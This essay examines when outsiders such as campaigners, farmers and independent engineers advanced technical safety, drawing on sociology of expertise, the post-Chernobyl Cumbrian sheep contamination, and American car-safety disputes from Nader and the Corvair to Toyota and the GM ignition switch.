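# When outsiders and amateurs have advanced technical safety fields, and when they have not

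## Who counts as an outsider, and what theory says about when outsiders are right

Technical safety fields are the knowledge and practices that keep cars, reactors, medicines, drinking water and software from harming people. Most of the work is done by engineers, scientists and officials employed by the companies that build a technology or the agencies that regulate it. Outsiders, who hold no such jobs, have also taken part, including campaigners, residents, patients, hobbyists and academics from other departments. Some found dangers that the professionals had missed, some spent years on dangers that did not exist, and some did harm. Sociologists have argued for half a century about when outsiders know something that insiders do not. The question now has practical importance for AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because outsiders helped found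 that field.

### Outsiders, amateurs and whistleblowers

An outsider is someone who criticises or contributes to a safety field without a job at the organisations that build or regulate the technology. An amateur is an outsider who also has no formal training or paid work in the field. A university physicist who criticises a reactor's design is an outsider but not an amateur, while a shopkeeper who makes the same criticism after a year of evening reading is both. A whistleblower starts as an insider and takes a safety concern past the normal chain of command, often to outsiders.

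All of these are matters of degree. A consultant who spends half the year on contracts for the regulator is less of an outsider than a campaigner who has never met an official. An engineer fired for whistleblowing becomes an outsider with unusually good information. Distance also depends on the question, since a hill farmer may be an amateur in radiation physics but a professional at raising sheep.

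Looser definitions make outsiders look more successful. *The genius of the amateur*, a Works in Progress essay on where scientific breakthroughs come from, counts as outsiders people from another discipline, people outside established institutions and people early in their careers. Werner Heisenberg qualifies because he was 25 when he developed the uncertainty principle, even though he was a trained physicist working with the leaders of his field. If being young is enough, a great many discoveries will count as the work of outsiders.

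### Three tests, and the trouble with remembered heroes

Showing that an outsider made something safer requires separate evidence for three claims. The first is that the outsider's warning or proposal was right. The second is that it changed practice, for example by leading a manufacturer to alter a design, a regulator to write a rule, or a hospital to drop a procedure. The third is that the change improved safety, meaning that it led to fewer deaths, injuries or dangerous exposures than would have occurred anyway.

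An outsider's warning can be correct and still be ignored until an accident happens. It can also be mistaken but change practice anyway, leaving people worse off. Sometimes a correct warning leads to a new rule but the injury rate continues on its existing trend, so nobody can show that the rule made anyone safer. Improved safety is usually the hardest result to show, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the change.

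Most writing on outsiders skips these tests and starts with the people everyone remembers. Works in Progress opens with a draper who first observed bacteria, a clockmaker who solved the problem of longitude and a musician who discovered Uranus. These examples are real, but they can't be used to estimate how often drapers and clockmakers are right, because the list leaves out those who were wrong. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, the bias that comes from studying only cases that ended a certain way, such as critics who were vindicated.

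A false alarm is a warning of a hazard that later evidence shows to be absent or negligible. A missed warning is a correct one that the responsible body did not act on in time. Missed warnings are recorded in inquiries and memoirs, while most false alarms leave nothing a historian would think to look up. This gap affects even careful scholarship. The sociologist Barry Turner searched British disaster inquiries for ignored warnings, so every case in his sample had ended in disaster.

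Evidence is stronger when its cases were not chosen for their success. Works in Progress cites a finding that after eminent scientists die, their close collaborators publish less, other scientists publish more, and the newcomers' work is more likely to become highly cited. The sample was chosen by deaths, which are unrelated to the quality of the newcomers' ideas, so the finding gives some reason to think that established figures keep useful work out. However, it concerns scientists outside a powerful circle, not amateurs.

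### Merton and Gieryn on who may speak

*Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, is the usual starting point for theory. Merton was writing about social groups in conflict, and his leading example was the call for a "black social science". He described two opposed doctrines. The Insider doctrine holds that members of a group have special or exclusive access to certain knowledge, which others are structurally unable to reach. The Outsider doctrine holds that people with no stake in the group see it more clearly because they are detached.

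Merton thought both doctrines were unstable because each classifies people by a single status, and everyone has several. The same problem arises in safety. A chemist may work for a university, live beside a plant and have a brother who works there. Calling that chemist an insider or an outsider relies on only one of those facts. Merton concluded that insiders and outsiders each contribute something and that knowledge comes from exchange between them, which is sensible but leaves open which outsiders to listen to.

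Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) explains how professions decide who counts as an outsider. Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University, studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science when they need to do so in public, whereas philosophers had long tried to find the property that makes something science. He used the term boundary-work for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science in order to place some other activity outside it. Scientists use boundary-work to gain authority and careers, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect research from political interference.

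Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who ran the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century and wanted public money and school time for science. One group of rivals was the clergy, who claimed credit when national prayer coincided with the end of a cattle plague or the recovery of a prince. Tyndall backed a proposal, never carried out, to test this by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. His other rivals were engineers and mechanics, many of them self-educated, who had built the steam engines and telegraphs with little help from scientists like him. Gieryn argues that scientists in such disputes describe their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on which description best helps them win the argument.

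A profession's refusal to hear someone is therefore poor evidence of whether that person is right or wrong, since the profession would have reasons to refuse either way. But people with an interest in where a boundary is drawn may still draw it in roughly the right place. Similar boundaries lead schools to teach chemistry but not alchemy, and funding agencies to pay physicists but not psychics.

### Two kinds of expertise

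Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, wanted a way to judge the boundary between insiders and outsiders as well as describe it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) write that fellow sociologists had shown that people without certificates sometimes know things that matter to technical decisions, and that decisions lose legitimacy when these people are shut out. But sociologists had not said how far participation in these decisions should extend, which Collins and Evans call the Problem of Extension.

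Their answer depends on what a person can do, and they found their categories by thinking about fieldwork. A sociologist who begins studying a group of physicists has no expertise in the subject. After long immersion, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field's work competently with its practitioners without being able to do it. The practitioners also have contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. A review of their later book in American Scientist gives Collins as the model case of interactional expertise, since he could talk competently with gravitational-wave physicists but could not run their experiments or follow their mathematics.

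Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They speak instead of experience-based experts, who are small groups of people with specialist skill that no institution has certified. They call the group able to judge a live technical dispute the core-set. It may number a dozen people, and a scientist outside it has no more technical authority on the question than any other citizen. On this view, a physicist who criticises reactors needs to have done work that bears on reactors, because a physics degree alone gives no authority on the subject.

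Having expertise is also different from having a stake. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying a group of hill farms overnight and keeping the farmers on as managers. As owners, the financiers now have a right to be heard, but the farmers still have all the knowledge about the sheep.

The scheme sometimes argues for less public involvement. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of an invited audience and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman offered this as proof that the method was safe. In December the American aviation authorities crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 filled with a kerosene designed to reduce fires. The aircraft burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts interpreted both tests differently. The train crash's organisers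 had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which could have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the flask's wagon, which could have dug in and worsened the blow. The aircraft had hit harder than planned, a steel pylon had entered an engine, and some passengers could have escaped the fire, which looked worse than it was. Millions of people saw the evidence but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Collins and Evans would have left both judgements to experts, including those working for environmental and safety groups.

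### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Both sides of this debate return to the contamination of British upland sheep farms after the Chernobyl accident. In the first week of May 1986, thunderstorms deposited radioactive caesium from the accident on the uplands. Government scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food measured 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hills of north-west England. The limit was 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst areas for three weeks. Anne Nisbet, in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026), puts the number affected nationally at about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the country's flock.

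The calculation behind the three-week ban was correct for lambs eating clean grass. A lamb that stops taking in caesium excretes it fast enough to halve its level about every 12 days, so three weeks would bring a lamb at 1,500 becquerels down to about 450. The scientists expected the grass to be clean because, in the lowland clay soils that researchers had studied, caesium binds to the clay and plant roots cannot take it up. But the fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil into the grass, into the sheep, and back into the soil. Researchers had previously studied upland soils only for physical matters such as erosion. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the first.

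Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers in the years after the ban. The knowledge he describes is of sheep and grass rather than soil chemistry. A hill farm raises many lambs each spring and has to sell them by autumn, before they eat out the small area of good pasture in the valley. The scientists advised farmers to hold the lambs there until caesium levels fell. One farmer said that the valley grass would be "reduced to a desert in days" and that the next year's breeding would suffer too. Farmers who took the advice and waited found the contamination as high as before, and some lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

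An experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, vindicated the farmers most clearly. Scientists wanted to know whether spreading bentonite on the ground would keep caesium out of the grazing. They fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers pointed out that fell sheep roam open hills and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

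The scientists were far too categorical about where the caesium came from, and some farmers were partly wrong too. The area of lasting contamination formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium and iodine over much the same hills. Many farmers concluded that Sellafield was the real source, and some said that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The scientists told public meetings that the ratio of caesium isotopes ruled out Sellafield. Caesium 134 decays much faster than caesium 137, so old material contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium 134 to caesium 137 was about one to ten in a typical Sellafield sample and one to two in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest included fallout from weapons tests and from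 the 1957 fire.

The farmers had reached this view in a reasonable way. They judged the scientists by their record, their willingness to admit mistakes and their employer. When farmers asked for caesium readings taken on the fells before 1986, the ministry sent figures for other places or later dates, apparently because it had never taken any. This kind of distrust is fairly useful for judging who may be hiding something, but much less useful for judging isotope ratios.

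Later versions embellish the story. According to a University of Iowa page on the case, the nuclear physicists predicted that the problem would last three weeks, while the farmers correctly predicted years, perhaps a decade. Wynne's paper contains no such prediction. In a BBC interview quoted by Nisbet, a Welsh farmer remembered presuming, as officials had said, that it would all be over in weeks or months. Ecologists have the best claim to have foreseen the duration. They told Wynne afterwards that they had known and had warned the government, but that physicists dominated the official advisory system and ignored them. If their own account is accurate, the missed warning about duration came from trained scientists with little influence over official advice, not from amateurs.

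The case meets the three tests to different degrees. The farmers' claims about grazing and fences were true. Practice changed slowly and mostly locally, as farmers helped the monitoring teams and came to trust scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they did not know. In 1997 government radiation experts discussed alternatives to the controls with farmers and other interested groups, who rejected most of them, and the restrictions stayed. They ended after international guidance had shifted attention from a fixed limit in meat to the dose a consumer would receive, and the Food Standards Agency had calculated that the most exposed consumers would receive no more than 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Farmers and their unions had kept asking when the controls would end, but a technical argument from inside the field ended them. As for safety,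 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 and found none over the limit. The official monitoring scheme was mostly responsible for that, with help from the farmers who gathered the sheep. Better listening in 1986 would have saved a lot of money and misery on the farms, but nobody has shown that it would have spared any consumer a harmful dose.

### The quarrel over what the farmers showed

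Collins and Evans see two groups of experts in the Cumbrian case, one of them without formal qualifications. The farmers had contributory expertise that the ministry lacked. But they did not have interactional expertise in the scientists' subject, so they could not put their points in a form the scientists would accept. Only one side needed to learn the other's language, and the scientists could have done it. Otherwise, the farmers needed a translator, such as a Greenpeace scientist, who understood both subjects well enough to convey their argument. Collins and Evans contrast the farmers with AIDS activists in San Francisco, who learned the language of clinical research and then got researchers to listen to them.

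Most of this is persuasive, but Collins and Evans seem to go too far when they credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. By Wynne's account, almost nobody had paid attention to radioactivity on the high fells before 1986. If it was there, the farmers had lived beside it without any means of detecting it.

Sheila Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* and Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* raised the first objections in the same journal in 2003, and Collins and Evans replied with *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*. Wynne's position is clearest in a later article, *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008). He argues that the dispute is over who decides what the question is, and complains that his critics think it is about how much expertise ordinary people have. In his account, officials announce that an issue is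 about risk, experts calculate the risk, and anyone still unhappy is assumed to have misunderstood the calculation. People may instead be worried about who controls the technology, whether the institutions deserve trust, or what the technology is for. Collins and Evans would leave these concerns to a separate political discussion. Wynne answers that the political and technical questions cannot be separated so neatly, because political choices have already shaped what the experts measure.

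Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, argues in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* (2022) that to produce credible facts for policy, experts must earn legitimacy in the same way credible politics does, by respecting different standpoints and drawing scattered opinions together. On this view, experts cannot settle who deserves a hearing by administering a test of expertise.

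The Cardiff group still defends its position. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, rejected the idea that debates about expertise have no bearing on post-truth politics. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, grant that science and politics can be as hard to separate as the oil and water in an emulsion, but argue that they are still different things, as oil and water are. Their test case is the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In the 1990s some British parents became convinced that it had caused their children's autism. Countries that adopted the vaccine showed no detectable rise in autism, and Collins and colleagues think this should have settled the question. They accuse Wynne and Jasanoff of siding with the parents, and Wynne of arguing like a lawyer with a client.

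Their evidence for the accusation is thin, consisting largely of their own recollections of academic meetings. These include Evans's notes of a 2008 workshop at which Wynne said that the parents were asking relevant questions and being unreasonably dismissed. A relevant question can still have a negative answer. But the comparison is useful. A farmer who says that fenced sheep will lose condition is predicting something that farmers can observe within a season. A parent who sees symptoms soon after an injection has also seen something real, but watching one child cannot show whether the injection caused them. That takes a comparison across thousands of children, which parents cannot make themselves. First-hand experience seems to be strong evidence about how things work locally, but weak evidence about causes that only show up in large numbers.

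A narrower version of Wynne's objection still holds, which is that a safety body can answer its own question correctly and still do damage it never set out to measure. In 1986 the ministry wanted to keep contaminated meat out of shops, and its monitoring did so. It was the farmers who asked whether a hill farm could survive the ministry's measures.

### Why most outside claims should fail

None of this is a reason to expect the typical outside claim to be right. Proposing a claim takes much less work than checking it. Anyone can suggest in a sentence that bentonite will fix a hillside, but finding out takes plots, controls and repeated measurement. Checking a claim that a vaccine causes a disease takes the health records of a country. Showing that an effect does not exist is especially laborious, and Collins and Evans suspect that this is why scientists sometimes bring in stage magicians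 to expose claims of the paranormal. When claims take almost no effort to make, people will make far more of them than anyone can investigate, and they have little reason to discard the weak ones first.

The other reason is that most of what experts believe in a reasonably rigorous field is correct. Suppose that 95 of a field's 100 working beliefs are sound, and that a perceptive critic is five times as likely to attack an unsound belief as a sound one. The five unsound beliefs then draw 25 attacks for every 95 on the sound ones, so about four in five attacks are mistaken. These figures are invented, but in any field that is mostly right, the larger number of sound beliefs raises the share of attacks that are mistaken. This can be checked against records of the valid-report rate, the share of incoming reports that the recipient confirms as real problems.

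Distance from the research makes people overconfident. Collins and Evans observe that researchers involved in a dispute stay doubtful for a long time, while people further away, who learn about the work from digests and news reports, quickly become certain.

Insiders, however, share training, tools and assumptions, so they tend to make the same mistakes and are unlikely to catch each other's. The ministry's scientists all had the clay soils in mind. Outsiders make more mistakes, and more varied ones, but occasionally one of their odd ideas turns up something no insider was looking for. How useful that is depends on how much work it takes to find the good idea among the others.

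### Six candidate conditions

If most outside claims fail and a few matter a great deal, it is useful to know what distinguishes those few. The theory and the Cumbrian case suggest six conditions. These are guesses at this stage, because one case, however much studied, cannot show which of them mattered.

- The outsider has access to evidence. The farmers watched their sheep every day, and could predict what fences would do. They had no caesium readings from before 1986, and on the source of the contamination they were left reading maps and motives.
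- Other people can check the claim. Thin sheep are visible to anyone. A suspicion that officials had measured the fells in secret and hidden the results is very hard to refute, and so it persuaded nobody who did not already share it.
- The outsider commands the field's language, or has a translator who does. If Collins and Evans are right, this matters even when the outsider knows more than the experts about the point at issue.
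- The outsider has allies inside. Scientists at the local research institute, local ministry staff and union officials dealt with the farmers as people they knew, and relations improved there while distrust of central government persisted.
- The recipient is able to sort reports. Someone has to do triage, deciding which reports deserve full investigation, and has to know enough to do it well. In 1986 the ministry does not seem to have had anyone in a position to see that a remark about fences was worth more than a theory about cooling towers.
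- The recipient is under pressure to act. The farmers' union pushed the government hard for compensation and got it. The warning about fences cost the scientists nothing to ignore, until the experiment failed.

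## Case histories of car safety campaigners and outside engineers

Car safety is a harder test of these six conditions than the Cumbrian fells, because its outsiders were sometimes wrong and the government counts the deaths. The best-known outsider is Ralph Nader, an American lawyer whose 1965 book attacked the car industry. He drew on more than twenty years of research into how crashes injure people, which an amateur had begun.

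### What falls taught about crashes

In 1917 Hugh DeHaven, an American learning to fly with the Royal Flying Corps in Canada, survived a mid-air collision but suffered severe internal injuries. He blamed the worst of them on his safety belt buckle. *Safety in accidents*, a history in the journal Technology and Culture, traces his life's work to his conviction that better design would have spared him those injuries. He had no research post. He worked as an inventor until 1933 and then began to study falls on his own, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*.

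DeHaven collected newspaper reports of people who had fallen between 50 and 150 feet. He calculated the forces in eight falls and compared them with the injuries. Ignoring air resistance, someone who falls 150 feet lands at about 67 miles per hour, so a fall is a reasonable stand-in for a car crash. The average deceleration, in multiples of gravity, is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. A 100-foot fall averages 200 times gravity if the body stops within six inches, and 50 times gravity if it stops over two feet of soft earth.

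A few well-documented survivors were enough for DeHaven to show that a body can survive the forces of a fall if something cushions and spreads the blow, though choosing only survivors would ruin an estimate of how often people survive falls. He published in 1942, and prominent academics took notice. With money from the National Research Council, he founded the Crash Injury Research project at Cornell that year to study aircraft accidents, and a similar project for cars in 1953, by which time he was no longer an amateur in any useful sense.

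William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, developed a theory of road safety. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, he separated what matters before a crash (such as brakes and sobriety), during it (such as padding and belts) and afterwards (such as ambulances). He attributed injury to too much energy reaching the body, or to energy reaching it too fast. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* lists the remedies that follow, such as producing less energy, slowing its release and blocking it from reaching people, none of which requires deciding whose fault the crash was.

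### Nader, the Senate and the detectives

Carmakers had long argued that drivers and roads caused accidents, and most American safety work focused on those two factors. Nader had disputed this in a law school paper and then in a 1959 magazine article. In 1964 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Labor Department official who had written a similar article, hired him as a consultant at $50 a day. Nader was an amateur in engineering, but the government had paid him to write a report on highway safety before he became famous.

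Much of Nader's evidence came from lawsuits. According to the Pop History Dig, a history website, there were more than 100 suits over the Corvair, a rear-engined car made by General Motors (GM), when he wrote *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He was not involved in any of them, but they gave him an unusual view of how a manufacturer's cars behaved and what its engineers knew. The book opened with the Corvair, then argued that nearly all American cars were needlessly dangerous to the people inside them.

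Abraham Ribicoff's Senate subcommittee was already investigating traffic safety, and its staff took Nader on as an unpaid adviser. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) counts 11 hearings, 46 witnesses and 1,600 pages of testimony across the whole inquiry. Ribicoff also made the car companies list the cars they had recalled for repair, and Time reported 426 recalls since the 1960 model year. On 10 February 1966 Nader, a lawyer, presented DeHaven's and Haddon's idea to the senators, saying that people who make mistakes, or are even drunk, should have a "second line of defense" in a car built to protect them in a crash.

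GM's investigation of Nader then greatly helped his campaign. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time*, an official history, that the company had paid for private detectives to look into Nader's politics, friends and sex life. The day after his testimony, two men following him lost him in a Senate building and asked a guard where he had gone. Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about it and told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." On 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologised in front of television cameras. Nader's book, which had sold modestly until then, became a bestseller. Nader sued, and GM settled for $425,000 in 1970. He used some of the money to found the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group.

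Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a dissenting vote, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966. The Act required the government to set safety standards for cars and banned the sale of cars that failed them. It also let inspectors into factories and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that the standards were due by the end of January and would apply to the 1968 models. Johnson chose Haddon, the leading theorist of crash injury, to run the new agency.

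Practice clearly changed, but it is harder to say how much credit Nader deserves. In 1964 Congress passed a law, the work of Representative Kenneth Roberts, requiring safety devices in cars bought for the federal government. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024) reproduces the specifications that followed in June 1965, five months before Nader's book came out. They included padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering wheels, safety door latches and dual brakes, much of what the government later required in every car. The carmakers also had little presence in Washington and lobbied badly. Some federal standards would probably have come without Nader. He seems to have made them come sooner and with more force. Robert Lutz, a GM executive who disliked him, said fifty years later that the book had "a seminal effect".

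### Whether the Corvair was unsafe

Nader's case against the Corvair, the car that made him famous, was much weaker. Each rear wheel of the 1960–63 model hung on a swing axle, which made the wheel tilt as it moved up and down. Nader argued that in a hard turn the rear tires could lose their grip and send the car into a spin or a roll. In September 1970 he wrote to the Secretary of Transportation that secret GM tests had proved the car "uniquely unstable". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agency, spent nearly two years studying the question.

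In its *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability*, NHTSA (1972) accepted that the car behaved unusually. Most cars understeer, so they run wide in a hard turn unless the driver turns the wheel further. The Corvair did this up to a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 times gravity. Between 0.4 and 0.5 it changed to oversteer, so the turn tightened without further steering, and beyond 0.6 nobody could control it. But ordinary drivers rarely exceed 0.3, and other cars lost their grip at about the same point as the Corvair.

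NHTSA's engineers also put a 1963 Corvair through violent turns and swerves in Texas, alongside a 1967 Corvair, a Ford Falcon, a Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault. They fitted each car with outriggers, side supports that touch the ground when the car is about to turn over. The outriggers touched the ground in some tests of the Volkswagen and the Renault, but never in tests of the Falcon, the Valiant or the Corvair. NHTSA concluded that the early Corvair had no abnormal potential for loss of control or rollover.

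The accident records were less favorable to GM than that conclusion suggests. They came from the car-crash project that DeHaven had founded, which counted crashes where rollover was the main cause of damage. The rates in the table are adjusted for drivers' ages.

| Data | Corvair | Other light American cars | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 1966–67 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 21.4% (with Renault) |
| Wider US study, rollovers without a prior collision | 14.8% | 10.9% | 28.0% |

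NHTSA called the Corvair's rate in the wider study "slightly higher", although it was about a third higher. The Utah figures cover only 206 Corvairs. Neither study supports the word "uniquely", because the Volkswagen rolled over about twice as often as the Corvair in both.

Nader called NHTSA's investigation a whitewash. The Corvair Society of America, an owners' club with an obvious interest, counters in *Unsafe at Any Speed?* that three independent engineers reviewed the investigation and agreed that the car had no safety defect (Resler, Wright and Caldwell, *Panel Evaluation of the NHTSA Approach to the 1960-1963 Corvair*, 1972). But Lamm notes in *The Flaws that Undid the Corvair* that many experts still thought the car too prone to spin. NHTSA conceded that nobody had validated its tests against real driving, and it refused a request for outside observers.

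The car-history website Ate Up With Motor has since found a more specific problem with NHTSA's tests. *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* starts with Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist who wrote in 1960 that the car's rear wheels would suddenly lose their grip in fast corners. Titus traced this to the suspension and found that about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver cured it by changing the angle of the rear wheels. NHTSA tested every car with its maximum load. One of Nader's associates had asked for a full-load test in addition to the others, but the agency ran only the full-load test. The added weight had therefore probably removed the fault that the engineers were testing for.

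The early Corvair probably had a fault when driven hard with one or two people aboard, and GM reduced it with an optional suspension kit and then a redesign for 1964. Nobody has shown that the fault made the car deadlier overall than its small rivals. The New Republic's *Nader and the Corvair* argues that this hardly matters, because every car of the time was dangerous by later standards. That is a sound defence of the 1966 Act, but it does not make the specific charge against the Corvair true. A reader in 1965 could not easily have told which claims in Nader's book had better evidence.

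### How many lives the standards saved

The largest figure comes from a campaign group, the Center for Auto Safety. It claims, and the Levin Center repeats, that the legal changes cut deaths by 80 per cent and saved 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965 and about 33,000 in 2014, so the 80 per cent must be a fall in deaths per mile driven. Better roads, faster ambulances and less drunk driving also contributed to that fall, but the Center attributes all of it to the law.

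Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, made a more careful estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012 in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (2015). Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of them, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) counts 31 types of technology that reduce deaths.

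Kahane estimated how many lives were saved by working backwards from recorded deaths. NHTSA had already estimated how much each technology reduces the risk of death, mostly by comparing crashes with and without it. The model takes the deaths in cars that had the technology and calculates how many people would have died without it. For example, if a belt halves the risk of dying in a crash and 100 belted people died in a year, about 200 would have died unbelted, so belts saved about 100. The model repeats this for each technology, counting each life saved only once.

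The total does not measure the effect of the 1966 Act. It begins in 1960, before any federal standards, and includes equipment that manufacturers might have fitted anyway. The calculation also relies on the assumption that people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman had disputed this assumption forty years earlier in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that if a crash is less likely to hurt them, drivers will accept a higher chance of having one to get somewhere faster.

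Peltzman fitted an equation to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using variables such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and then projected the death rate to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the new safety devices, but the actual death rate was close to his projection, as would be expected if the standards had no effect. His yearly figures suggested that fewer car occupants died but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose, the pattern that riskier driving would produce.

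Peltzman's conclusion depends on the reliability of a projection from 19 years of data. The American death rate had been falling for decades but rose from 5.2 per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.6 in 1964, and a small change in the equation alters its predictions. John Graham and Steven Garber reworked his analysis in 1984 and found that the result depended heavily on the mathematical form he had chosen. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, objected that Peltzman had not separated cars built to the new standards from older ones. When Robertson compared the two groups in 1981, he found fewer occupant deaths in the newer cars and no increase in the pedestrian deaths they caused. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than the government had predicted, with no significant evidence that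 drivers became more reckless.

These replies seem strong enough to reject a complete offset, though a small one is hard to rule out. A small offset would make Kahane's total somewhat too high, because a method that starts from crashes can't detect the extra crashes that feeling safer might cause.

The writer Malcolm Gladwell, quoted by the Reason Foundation, makes a different criticism. America had the lowest road death rates in the world before Haddon, and later fell to eleventh place. Gladwell blames Haddon's preference for protection that works without the driver's help, and points to other countries that made people wear belts. The ranking proves little, since other countries had more room to improve. But belts account for more than half of Kahane's total, they only work when worn, and American states began to require their use only in the 1980s. The campaign was right that cars could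 protect people in crashes, but it was probably too slow to press for the cheapest way of getting people to use that protection.

### Audi, Toyota and cars that ran away

In the 1980s hundreds of American drivers reported that their Audi 5000 had shot forward while they pressed the brake. The Center for Auto Safety and other groups demanded a recall. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi whose accelerator pedal went down by itself. The pedal moved because an expert who testified for injured owners had drilled into the transmission and fed in pressure from outside.

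NHTSA published a general study of sudden acceleration in 1989. Its engineers reasoned that brakes can hold a car even with the engine at full power. A car could therefore run away from a driver who was braking hard only if the brakes and throttle failed at the same moment and then both recovered without leaving a trace. It was far more likely that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Many incidents began as the driver shifted out of park, and the pedal layout in some cars made the mistake easier.

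The Audi drivers believed what they reported. A driver who presses the accelerator while meaning to brake has no reason to doubt that it is the brake, and so presses harder when the car surges forward. The Cumbrian farmers had been right about what they saw their sheep do each year, but the Audi drivers were reporting the position of a foot they could not see, during a few seconds of panic.

Even so, this false alarm may have made cars safer. Audi fitted a lock that keeps the lever in park until the driver presses the brake, and other manufacturers adopted it. The campaigners had blamed the wrong cause, but the lock stops drivers from making the actual mistake, pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, as they shift out of park.

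Toyota's case was more complicated because some of its cars did have defects. In August 2009 an off-duty policeman and three of his relatives died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of their borrowed Lexus. Toyota recalled millions of cars for loose mats and sticking pedals. Many owners and safety campaigners suspected the electronic throttle instead, and Congress pressed NHTSA to investigate. The agency brought in NASA engineers, who examined the hardware and more than 280,000 lines of software.

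In February 2011 NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault that could explain the large, dangerous throttle openings drivers had described. Its engineers added that this did not prove that such a fault was impossible. NHTSA attributed the incidents to floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

Lawyers for injured drivers then hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that controls machines. His team studied Toyota's source code in a guarded room for many months, longer than NASA had spent. In October 2013 he told an Oklahoma jury that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not detect this. He also said NASA had wrongly believed the memory had error correction. The jury found against Toyota over a 2007 crash that had killed a passenger, and awarded $3 million.

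Barr was an outsider with full contributory expertise and access to the evidence, so his criticisms of the code deserve respect. But he showed only that the software could fail in this way, not that it had failed in that car or any other on the road. Most of his analysis stayed under court seal, so other engineers could not check it. Toyota's own account is hard to trust, because the company admitted in 2014 that it had misled the public about the mats and pedals, and paid a $1.2 billion penalty. The evidence still favours NHTSA's explanation for most of the incidents. Badly designed software may have caused a few, but nobody is likely to find out how many.

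### A switch with the wrong spring

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and slid into another car. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired Mark Hood, a consulting engineer in Florida, to examine the ignition switch. At first, Hood could not explain why the key had slipped out of the "run" position. He then bought a replacement switch, sold under the same part number, and compared the two. The new switch took more force to turn because the small spring-loaded plunger that holds the key in position was longer.

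GM had changed the ignition switch in 2006 without changing its part number. In cars with the old switch, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key and cut the engine. The driver then lost power steering, and the air bags would not inflate. GM's engineers had known for years that the switch turned too easily, but had treated stalling as an inconvenience. The unchanged part number had misled people who were trying to work out why later cars did not have the problem.

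NHTSA had the relevant information but did not connect it. In 2007 and again in 2010, its staff considered a formal investigation of air bags that failed to inflate in these cars, but the agency decided against it both times. A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash had already linked the key's position to the air bags in a 2007 report. GM began its recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

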